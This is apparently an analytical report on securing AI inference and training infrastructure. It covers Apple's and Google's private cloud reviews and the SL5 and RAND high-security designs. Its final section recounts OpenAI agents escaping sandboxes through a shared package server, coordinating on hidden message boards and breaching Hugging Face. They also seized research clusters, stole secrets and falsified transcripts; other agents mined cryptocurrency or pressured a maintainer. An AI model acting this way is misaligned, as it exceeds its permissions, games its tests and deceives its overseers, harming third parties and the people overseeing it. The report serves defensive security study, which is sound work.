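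Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so this version was handling some requests before all of them were in place, even though the requirements were two years old. Apple also promised bounty researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, which should make them less dependent on virtual ones.

### Google's Private AI Compute

In 2025 Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, which sends requests from phones to Gemini models running on Google's own AI chips. The servers along the way process requests inside trusted execution environments, and relays at Cloudflare or Fastly hide the user's IP address. At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server programs but not the programs themselves. Only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could check whether a component had been compromised. Everyone else had to rely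 largely on a review that Google commissioned.

Ten consultants from NCC Group, a security consultancy, worked on the project between spring and autumn 2025, and the firm's *Public Report* (2025) announced the results. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total effort at 100 person-days, with 21 spent on the architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public report. The consultants did not review the phone apps or the AMD technology that protects the intermediate servers.

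Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory and interrupt the service. The third arises because a phone contacts an identity server shortly before it sends an anonymous request. An insider who could see activity at both ends might match the two by their timing, especially when few people were using the service. They considered this the most prominent privacy risk, because an insider might do it alone and would probably not be caught. Google replied that the large number of users makes matching difficult.

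Google had not finished the main repairs when the report came out. It was developing fixes for the two memory problems and designing one for a weakness in the encryption protocol. It said it had already repaired a verification tool that could be made to display a false result. Neither company said how many hours any repair took. The architecture review sensibly came before the detailed code review, but the public report does not identify any design change that resulted from it.

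The consultants could not check everything themselves. To find out whether a crashing program would save users' data, they watched a shared screen while Google staff crashed three programs, and no memory dumps appeared. They could not confirm that user data stayed within those three programs, and had to accept Google's word that error messages would never contain user data.

The consultants also looked at more than 370 other internal services to which the system could send data. An hour on each would have taken 46 eight-hour days, but they had only 44 days for that entire stage, which included four other components. They therefore examined each service only lightly, with limited background information.

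Apple had removed many general-purpose tools from its nodes, while Google built its service into infrastructure it already used. This gave Google established security procedures and enormous capacity, which Google says can serve millions of queries a second. But it also left the reviewers with many more connections to understand. Anderson and colleagues still concluded that users get strong protection from a rogue administrator, though not from Google acting as a whole. They considered that limit unavoidable because whoever designs the hardware could build in a way to extract data. The same reasoning applies to Apple's chips.

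Google planned to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence and to add the service to its bounty program, which would bring it closer to Apple's approach.

### Turning requirements into tests

A promise to take privacy seriously gives a red team nothing definite to attack. Each of Apple's requirements is a claim that a tester can try to disprove:

| Requirement | A test it suggests | Published result |
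|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Send several requests and look for effects of the earlier ones | Dittmar and colleagues found none |
| Enforceable guarantees | Try to get data out by an unapproved path | Drinor redirected the logs |
| No privileged runtime access | Try to change how a node behaves without new signed software | Drinor did so with a file written during startup |
| Non-targetability | Try to link requests to each other | Dittmar and colleagues found a way, but only the node handling a request has all the data it needs |
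| Verifiable transparency | Alter a node and see whether its attestation changes | It did not change for files on the writable disk |

If a node's answers show no trace of earlier requests, the node may have deleted those requests, or it may have stored them without using them. Searching the virtual node's memory and disk after each answer would be a better test of deletion.

Design can also reduce the number of things to test. If ten services can read a secret, such as an unreleased checkpoint in training storage, a red team has to examine ten routes to it. The team should also consider combinations of services, because an attacker may use a small flaw in one to reach a larger flaw in another. Ten services form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size, including single services. A team with 40 days could spend four days on each service, but would then have no time for combinations.

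Now suppose that only one gateway can read the secret and the other services have to send requests to it. The team could spend 20 days attacking the gateway and 20 testing whether another route to the secret exists. To test this, they would list every account with permission to read the secret, try to reach it from neighboring networks, and search for copies in backups, logs and crash reports. They would repeat these tests during startup, updates and recovery from failures, when the normal rules may not apply. Drinor's attack, for example, worked because darwin-init wrote files before the node's usual protections were running.

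The benefit of a single gateway depends on the claim that there is no other route. As a rough calculation, suppose each service has a 5 percent chance, independent of the others, of containing a serious flaw that the testers miss. The chance of at least one such flaw is 40 percent with ten services and 5 percent with one gateway, if there is no other route. A 20 percent chance of an unnoticed and usable route raises the gateway design's total risk to 24 percent, and a 37 percent chance makes it no better than the original design. A gateway that does the work of ten services may also be more complicated than any of them, and so more likely to have a flaw.

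### Scope, effort and cost

NCC Group excluded AMD's memory protection from its review of Google's system and so took it on trust. Google's goal of protecting users even from an administrator with deep control of its servers depended on that protection. Five months after the report, the Fabricked attack showed that a malicious cloud provider could turn it off on some servers. It is not publicly known whether the attack would have worked on Google's machines.

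The small number of published flaws in PCC is also hard to interpret because Apple has not said how many people have tested the service, how long they spent or how many reports it has rejected. A million-dollar reward may attract skilled researchers, or they may prefer easier targets. Drinor found an empty validation function in source code that anyone could read, which suggests that few people had looked closely at that part. By comparison, readers know that Google's review produced 11 findings in 85 person-days of testing, but not how many more another 85 would have produced.

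There is even less evidence on cost. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment, called the design exceptional and the effort behind it extremely high, but gave no figure. Neither Apple nor Google has compared its costs with those of adding the same protections to an existing service. Apple's move to Google Cloud might have provided a partial comparison, since Apple had to fit its old requirements to other companies' hardware, but it has not published what that work cost or how long it took.

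## Two designs against nation-states: the SL5 Standard and RAND's inference data center

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep users' requests private, and did much less to keep its model's weights secret. In 2026, two groups published designs that instead protect weights so valuable that a major state might spend years trying to steal them. The SL5 Task Force puts training, inference and everything else that handles the weights behind the same kind of boundary, while RAND proposes a facility that only runs finished models.

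Both groups designed for the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, a state operation with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Nobody has reported building a full-size facility to either design, so there are no red-team results to compare.

### Grouping systems by access to the weights

The Institute for Security and Technology, the US nonprofit that hosted the task force, reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that about 50 people from AI labs, chip makers, data center operators and government took part. Draft 0.1 of the group's SL5 Standard is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, meaning it keeps the catalogue's text and adds stricter instructions for AI data centers.

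The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends the same approach, after finding that the common standards were not designed for AI training. For example, those standards assume that a security team can inspect traffic between parts of a network, but the accelerators in a training cluster exchange far too much data for that. The SL5 Standard largely avoids the problem by putting the whole cluster inside one boundary and controlling what crosses it.

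The design has two layers. The outer layer is the SL5 network, where the developer builds, trains and runs its protected models. It has no connection to any outside network. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves. Any system that needs direct access to protected weights belongs in an enclave, so training, inference and fine-tuning take place there, as does interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Staff do other work in the outer layer, including experiments on less sensitive models.

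This grouping suits reinforcement learning, because the trainer and its rollout servers can share an enclave. But an enclave does not by itself separate training from inference, so an intruder who takes over an inference server may find the training machines on the same subnetwork. A developer could put training and inference in separate enclaves, but would then have to transfer every new model from the training enclave to the inference enclave.

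The outer layer is necessary because an enclave's limits on outgoing data protect only large files. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, pointed out in a May 2025 talk that a secret training method may be just a couple of lines of code. A developer has to rely on the air gap around the whole network, and on the people inside it, to protect such methods.

### Moving code in and results out

Inside an enclave, machines run only code that engineers have tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding environments there, so researchers cannot try out code interactively where the weights are kept. The rules are looser in the outer network, where AI models may write and run experiments without a full human review, as long as the experiments run on confined machines with few privileges.

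The draft suggests a way for a protected model to do research under these rules. The model runs inside an enclave and writes a high-level plan for an experiment, which leaves the enclave as a short text. A less capable model in the outer network then writes the code and runs it. If the results are good enough to use on the protected model, engineers test and sign the new code before they install it in the enclave.

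Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so an attacker who controls all the software cannot raise the limit. The draft leaves developers to calculate the limit, and the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Developers can reduce those outputs, for example by removing the model's reasoning inside the enclave. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, this shrinks the outgoing text by 90 percent, and the limit can be ten times lower.

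The limit gives a red team a number to check its results against, which a team attacking an ordinary network doesn't have. The NIST control behind the limit already calls for exfiltration tests at set intervals. Testers could put a dummy model in an enclave, take over as many machines as they can, and measure how much of the file they get out in a week.

Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the outbound limit travels on encrypted physical media under guard, which makes it very hard to train one model at several sites. If a courier takes six hours, two enclaves can exchange weights four times a day, far short of the 100 updates in the earlier reinforcement learning example. The draft lists distributed training as an open question, and until someone solves it, a developer has to fit each protected training run into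 one facility.

The outer network can cover several sites. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, each from a different maker, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose it. Enclave traffic that leaves the shielded area, even to reach the next building, must also run through hardened conduit or lines with alarms, although it is already encrypted.

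### Chips, buildings and staff

The SL5 Standard assumes that the server hosting each accelerator may be compromised. The accelerator must keep its own keys, block the server's main processor from reading its memory, and encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators. It must also reject unsigned firmware, prove its identity and configuration through attestation, and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's current protected mode meets some of these requirements but leaves GPU memory unencrypted.

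Signing each program is not enough either, because a hostile server might run small, individually harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. The draft suggests having the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved sequence, or combining many small operations into larger ones that engineers have checked as a whole. It leaves open whether either method is practical for training and inference.

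Every system that can reach protected information over the network must be in a "Red Zone," a sealed and shielded area built to US rules for handling top-level intelligence. It normally has no windows, and no wireless devices are allowed inside. Racks that process protected weights also need their own shielding, because spies can learn secrets from the radio signals electronics give off, and a capable model might vary those signals to send a message out. The specified shielding cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

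Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) puts Project Rainier, an Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. At 32 processors per cabinet, a site of that size would need about 14,700 shielded cabinets.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Every applicant fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the US government's security clearance form, and the company rechecks them every 13 to 18 months. But a private company cannot search government intelligence files, and the draft says private vetting is limited and developers may need the government's help to meet this threat model. It also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to the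 same standard, and whether privacy laws in states such as California allow the monitoring it calls for.

### Screening incoming data

A developer with air-gapped systems still needs outside training data. Under the SL5 Standard, all of it arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated filters scan it for poisoned training examples, hidden instructions and malicious code. Data that passes can move inside, while anything suspicious stays in quarantine until a person has reviewed either all of it or a sample large enough to check the filters.

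According to the draft, even the best available filters cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. Help Net Security describes research showing that the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. For example, if 200 poisoned documents are enough and an attacker plants 10,000, a filter that catches 98 percent of them still lets 200 through.

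False alarms add to the difficulty. If a developer screens a billion documents and the filter wrongly flags one in a thousand, people have to review a million documents. At a minute each, that is more than eight years of work for one person. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks.

### A facility that only runs models

The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty because no training takes place in the facility. RAND describes purpose-built sites that rely on strict partitions, one-way data diodes and formally verified protocols to protect a finished model, its algorithms and the data it processes.

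Partitioning divides a facility into parts that each do one job and have only the access that job needs. For example, one part might check incoming requests, another run the model, and a third release the answers. An attacker who takes over the first part with a malicious request still cannot access the weights, unless they can also abuse the messages that pass between the parts.

A data diode lets data through in one direction only. In the strictest kind, the receiving side has no hardware that could send anything back. A software rule against replying is weaker, because an intruder might change it. Ordinary network connections rely on replies to confirm what has arrived and request anything missing. A diode blocks those replies, so the sender has to include extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

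An inbound diode can deliver requests to a model without letting a thief pull the weights out along the same line. But the service also has to return answers, and an outbound diode could carry weights as easily as text. That exit needs a limit on transfer speed or a strict check on what passes through, much like the exit from a weight enclave. Diodes also make a red team's analysis much simpler, because testers can rule out any attack that needs two-way communication over a single line, provided the device really is one-way.

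Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit always meets a stated requirement. For example, engineers might prove that an output gateway never releases more than 4,000 bytes for one request. A proof covers every possible input, while tests can only cover a sample, because even a 64-byte message can take 2^512 values.

The proof still covers only the written requirement, and it assumes that the hardware works as described. If nobody had set a requirement for timing, a gateway could obey its length limit and still leak information through the timing of its messages. Red teams would therefore have less reason to search verified parts for ordinary coding errors and more reason to attack the assumptions behind the proofs.

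It is easier to prove things about small programs than large ones. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the codebases of leading AI labs can contain billions of lines. RAND proposes formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance, and wants every part of the facility to have as few features as possible. AI tools that write proofs should reduce the work, but people still have to decide what to prove.

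### What a site without training can leave out

A facility that does no training doesn't need internet connections for collecting data, filters for poisoned training examples or new research code every day. It can also store the weights in a form servers can read but not alter. Because the weights should never change, any mismatch with their original fingerprint indicates a problem.

The site can also be much smaller. In the earlier example, a one-terabyte model fit on 16 GPUs in two servers, which can serve a limited number of users. Two servers are easier to guard than 14,700 cabinets, and a team can afford to shield them better.

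However, the facility protects a model only after it arrives. A state that copied the weights during training doesn't need to break in, and a model poisoned during training is still poisoned. Nevo suggests using early inference sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous only after training. This is sensible, but the model will already have spent months somewhere less secure.

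RAND acknowledges that its design has drawbacks, including fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Fixed software helps testers, because their results stay valid until the system changes, but it makes hardening harder. If someone finds a serious flaw a year later, the operator has to prepare a new version, verify it again and bring it into a facility designed to restrict what enters. Better models have to go through the same process, so users wait longer for them. RAND says these constraints limit general use, so it recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

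| | SL5 Standard | RAND's inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside the boundary | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability | Running finished models |
| Connections | None to outside networks, and a capped exit from each enclave | Limited, with one-way diodes |
| Software | Changes after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Readiness | Target of 2028 or 2029, with some parts needing years of preparation | Possible today with proven technology, according to RAND |
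| Intended use | A developer's own most sensitive work | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |

In their March talk *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe how they arrived at such a restricted design while planning an AI data center that could withstand attacks by a state. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent, not a list of known attacks. They then listed each step in the data center's work, cut every step and feature it could do without, and set rules for how the remaining parts must behave. After several rounds, they had chosen fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. They also accepted that the service would be available only intermittently and would respond with a delay.

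Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside." They also told executives that agreeing on a strategy first saves money and allows faster work, "2 days vs 2 months." Figures for the value of early security design are rare, but this one is a single line on a slide, with no explanation of which task took two days or how they estimated the two months. At most, it covers time spent on planning, not later testing or repairs.

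### Preparing early and activating late

The task force's first draft mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. The task force argues that developers cannot add these at short notice, so they have to start now if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank study that drew on 21 experts, found that it is simpler and cheaper to build security features in from the beginning than to add them later, and that sometimes there is no other way. In TIME's *Exclusive Report*, Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, warns of dozens of "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted." None of the three sources compares measured costs.

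The claim is most convincing for chips. A chip maker has to include protected memory and a secure identity before it sends the design to the factory, and a customer cannot add them afterwards. For example, no update can fix the weakness in Intel's memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited. But developers replace accelerators every few years, so a site with unsuitable chips could get better ones in the next round if chip makers have heard the requirements in time. Nvidia's Rubin generation comes with encryption across a whole rack, according to VentureBeat. The encryption has to keep up with links that carry 3.6 terabytes a second for each GPU, twice the speed of the previous generation.

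Buildings are less clear-cut. Owners can rebuild them, and many will have to, because older data centers cannot otherwise run modern AI racks, according to Help Net Security. The larger cost may be idle hardware. At DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour, 471,000 processors are worth about $22.6 million a day, so closing a site of that size for three months would waste around $2 billion of computing. The owner could reduce the loss by rebuilding one section at a time.

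Some experts still think retrofits are worth studying. In 2025 Nevo wanted the government to study which existing facilities it could convert to SL5. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) addresses how to add protection against covert signals to an existing data center, in this case to help verify international agreements on AI.

Whether to prepare early depends on how likely the site is to need SL5. At a hypothetical $2 billion site, preparation might add $200 million to the price, while rebuilding later might cost $800 million. Preparation would then be worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5 were above 25 percent. If downtime during the rebuild cost another $800 million, the threshold would drop to 12.5 percent. Nobody has published real figures of this kind, and without them "cannot be retrofitted" may just mean that a retrofit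 is slow and expensive.

The task force also wants developers to be able to activate SL5 quickly once they decide to. The draft allows six months, while the Institute for Security and Technology gives three to six months on its task force page and one to three in its staff profile *Lisa Thiergart*. The buildings, chips and vetted staff are meant to be ready beforehand, so these short timelines do not contradict the warning about retrofits. The developer would use the final months to cut connections, move the weights and change how people work.

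Even so, six months looks optimistic. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) allows 6 to 12 months to implement 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, attackers two levels below those SL5 is meant to stop. A developer would have to finish most of that work, and much of SL4, before the six months began. It would also have to identify every process that depends on an outside connection, which Anthropic found to be a considerable task even when the aim was only to limit traffic.

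Rehearsals would be the best evidence. A developer could disconnect one team for a week and record which jobs stopped, how long repairs took and how many exceptions people asked for. Thiergart's group is now a company and is building mock SL5 data centers with leading labs, according to a profile by MATS, a research training program. Results from the mock data centers could show whether six months is realistic.

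### Cost, lost productivity and public customers

Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and require a partnership between government and industry. Security would presumably account for only part of that, since much of the money would go to the accelerators and power that any large AI data center needs. The estimate is also less alarming when compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that companies plan to spend, mostly on AI data centers, according to IAPS.

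Who should pay is a harder question. If a foreign state steals a company's weights, the company bears only part of the damage, so IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security. Nevo adds that a company will fall behind if it invests heavily in security and its competitors don't. A developer that believes it is in a close race may consider a few months' delay worse than a theft that might never happen.

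Slower work for researchers could be a greater burden than the cost of construction. An engineer who is debugging often makes a small change and runs the program to see the result, dozens of times a day. If testing and signing each change took two hours, they could try only about four in an eight-hour day. The SL5 Standard reduces this delay by keeping as much work as possible outside the enclaves, but some faults appear only when the code runs on the full model.

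Thiergart, who wants SL5, made several of these objections in the 2025 talk. Government-style secrecy, in which each person knows only a small part of the work, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. US security clearances take too long, many key engineers are not US citizens, and few of them would move to a remote site in the desert. The draft adapts government practice to some of these conditions, for example with private vetting. Each adaptation reduces security somewhat, and it is hard to tell how much protection remains against an attacker who can spend years placing one person inside.

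The SL5 network has no outside connections and nothing that the public can reach, so it cannot serve ordinary commercial customers. In the same talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. The draft seems to allow inference for internal use, and the MATS profile likewise describes SL5 as protection for labs' "core internal operations."

A developer can keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell a weaker one, but an enclave adds little protection for a model whose weights are also on public servers. SL5 therefore has a large hidden cost, the lost income from any model that a developer keeps in an enclave instead of releasing.

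RAND's facility could handle outside requests, but it could hardly run a popular chatbot. The service Comer and Young planned would have delays and interruptions, but it might suit an agency that sends in a batch of documents in the evening and collects the analysis the next morning.

Keeping a model in one guarded facility also makes it easier to destroy. Help Net Security reports that Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. TIME cites a Gladstone estimate that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Keeping copies of the model in several enclaves would help against sabotage, but each copy gives thieves another target.

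### What current rules require

RAND (2024) published its five levels as guidelines and warned against treating them as requirements. US federal policy has also stayed voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order creates no licensing or permit system.

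In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They also agreed to internal checks, outside audits and oversight by their boards.

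CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* covers the December announcement that set the deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

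These standards mostly concern a model's behavior, while SL5 mainly concerns theft by spies. The two overlap when the threat is a model breaking into other systems. A boundary that keeps an AI agent off other networks would help a company show that its models cannot "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," as the companies have promised. But a company could also try to meet that promise with monitoring alone, and the accord does not require anyone to separate training from inference.

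The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code does not require an air gap or SL5.

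More detailed US standards may come from NIST. Its draft on AI data centers responds to the call in the administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security sites, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft contains only basic recommendations, but NIST (2026) also scheduled talks on the SL5 Standard and RAND's SL3 controls for a workshop on AI data center security. Even if a resulting standard were voluntary, governments could require it in contracts or as a condition for exporting chips, as IAPS proposes.

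## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: test environments that were not isolated

The SL5 Standard relies on confined machines to keep AI models' experiments safe. OpenAI was already running agents on machines it believed were confined. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test on those machines reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About a week later, other agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

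Separating training from customer-facing inference would not have prevented the attack, because models that OpenAI was testing carried it out. Such tests often run without the safeguards of a public service. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a single research platform that provided sandboxes for both training and evaluation.

### The platform before the incident

OpenAI described its research infrastructure in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. The security measures were meant mainly to prevent the theft of unreleased weights and research secrets. Jobs could contact only approved outside destinations, and access to weights required more than one person's approval. These are good defenses against an outsider or a hijacked employee account, but they are weaker if the attack comes from a job that has a legitimate reason to use a shared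 service.

By 2026 each agent run had its own container, with network rules that depended on the task. Some runs had no internet access, and others could browse through a controlled cache. To install software, the containers used Artifactory, an internal package server that kept copies of public software packages so that no container had to contact a public site directly. But the server the containers connected to could itself reach the internet.

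### What OpenAI assumed and what existed

| Period in 2026 | Boundary OpenAI assumed | Boundary that existed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents in separate runs cannot communicate | They shared a package server and could leave files on it | An internal team, in late May |
| From May 26 | Runs without internet access are offline | The package server could fetch things from the internet for them | The same team |
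| June 26 to July 4 | Agents can only use the package server as ordinary users | A flaw let them become its administrators | A monitoring tool on June 27, then responders after an outage |
| July 8 to 13 | The rebuilt package server is safe | Other flaws in it led back to the internet | Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Sandboxes are separate from the research cluster that supports them | Agents could reach the cluster and its stored credentials | OpenAI's monitoring tool |

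The earliest failures happened during reinforcement learning. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents tasks that depended on files they could not reach. One agent left a note on the package server asking whether anyone had the missing file, and others found the note and added their own. The agents could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared login. Two weeks later, agents were using a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

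Training sometimes rewarded this behavior, because an agent that got around a broken task by tampering with its surroundings could score as well as one that solved the task properly. OpenAI later found that such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. That model had therefore already practiced on the service meant to help confine it when its cybersecurity tests began.

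On June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator rights, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were leaving each other messages, but advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic made the package server unavailable. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized account and signs that someone had taken over the server.

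They removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server. The tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. Like SAP's first repair to its AI platform in 2024, this one fixed particular flaws but left in place the connection that made them useful to an attacker.

### The attack on Hugging Face

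METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next few days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden value as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a new message board on the package server. Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, and an agent could leave a message with only the permissions for installing packages. The agents that found the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

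OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent that tried to connect to the internet directly, so it went through the package server instead. Other agents found Hugging Face passwords and access tokens that people had accidentally published. They used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026).

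METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had found a way to calculate the hidden values without breaking into anything, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20.

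METR's numbers are estimates. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying events between July 7 and 13, and had to rely on AI models for much of the reading. METR's chief scientist called those models "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR did not investigate the events in May, the July 19 intrusion or the repairs, so the evidence for those comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

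The two organizations also describe the logs differently. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent ran. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if the monitors use a separate record. Either way, a test environment needs logs that the agent under test cannot write to.

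### July 19

The July 13 agents had stolen the key that the package server used to sign administrator logins and left copies in the server's storage. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found the key and made themselves administrators again. From there they gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI's timeline also records an agent taking over part of the running test, including connection points that other agents were using.

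A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The agents read the secrets and took over the cluster during those five and a half hours. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behavior, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out danger within another 30 minutes. Under those deadlines, the tests would have stopped at about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before OpenAI's timeline records the theft of the secrets.

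OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data or products. The boundary between its research and customer systems may therefore have held, although the agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to attack it.

### Repairs, delays and cost

After July 19, OpenAI fixed flaws and changed the architecture. It blocked ExploitGym from running, rebuilt the compromised cluster, and initially cut off all outgoing connections from the sandboxes. It also required every sandbox to run in its own small virtual machine instead of just a container. OpenAI then removed the package server from the platform. By July 25, it had stopped all training and inference on the main model involved.

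In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that an intruder may take over any one machine or service. High-risk code runs behind two independent network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster. Engineers are isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes share. OpenAI is also building automated red teams that regularly test whether the barriers still work.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. On August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some research jobs were slowly resuming, and others needed more upgrades first. OpenAI acknowledges significant costs and delays but gives no total in money or working time.

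Two other figures partly measure the work that followed the incident. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September, with faster growth after the incident. Much of that work was unrelated to repairing sandboxes. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, to analyze the incident in roughly one week.

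Monitoring adds a continuing computing load, which can be about 20 percent of the computing power used by the inference it checks, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's statements. At that rate, monitoring a test that uses 1,000 GPUs takes another 200. This is much more than the roughly 3 percent loss that researchers measured on a well-tuned sealed inference server. OpenAI requires this monitoring for tool-using training and tests on its more capable models, so it would be doing some of it even if its sandboxes had been better isolated.

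### Realistic tests and safe tests

A test of hacking ability has to give the model something to attack. A test of programming or research ability may need access to software packages and websites, as well as hours of uninterrupted work. Each connection makes the test more like real use but also gives the model another possible way out of the test environment.

Blocking a connection can also cause trouble if the task still depends on it. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more when the tools or internet access they expected didn't work. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting an agent report one and stop, would have taken away much of the motive for cheating, though it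 would not have made the sandbox any stronger.

Testers could reduce the risk by leaving a model's normal safeguards on. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software from its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But a developer who wants to know what a criminal could do with a model has to test it without those safeguards. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once. With seven attackers instead of 700, one agent could still have found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others, as one did on July 10.

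The same month, the UK AI Security Institute ran a less restricted test, giving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turning off its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The test relied on the model to leave outsiders alone, so no network barrier failed. Instructions were a poor substitute for such a barrier. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

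Alibaba had reported a similar problem during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an agent in reinforcement learning opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine and used training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. Alibaba's researchers found out when the company's cloud firewall flagged unusual traffic, and at first they suspected an ordinary security problem.

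Limits on internet access can also fail. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* is a preliminary outside analysis of about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The analysts think these agents were supposed to only read the web but found a way to write to it and shared answers to their task. They believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

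Many tests can use substitutes for live connections. Engineers can load approved packages onto a disk that every sandbox can read but none can change, which also removes one place where agents could leave messages. They can record the websites a task needs and put practice targets inside the same closed network. Somebody has to keep these copies up to date, and a model may behave differently if it detects that the websites are recordings. For the few tests that need the live internet, a developer could run fewer agents at a time, with a person watching.

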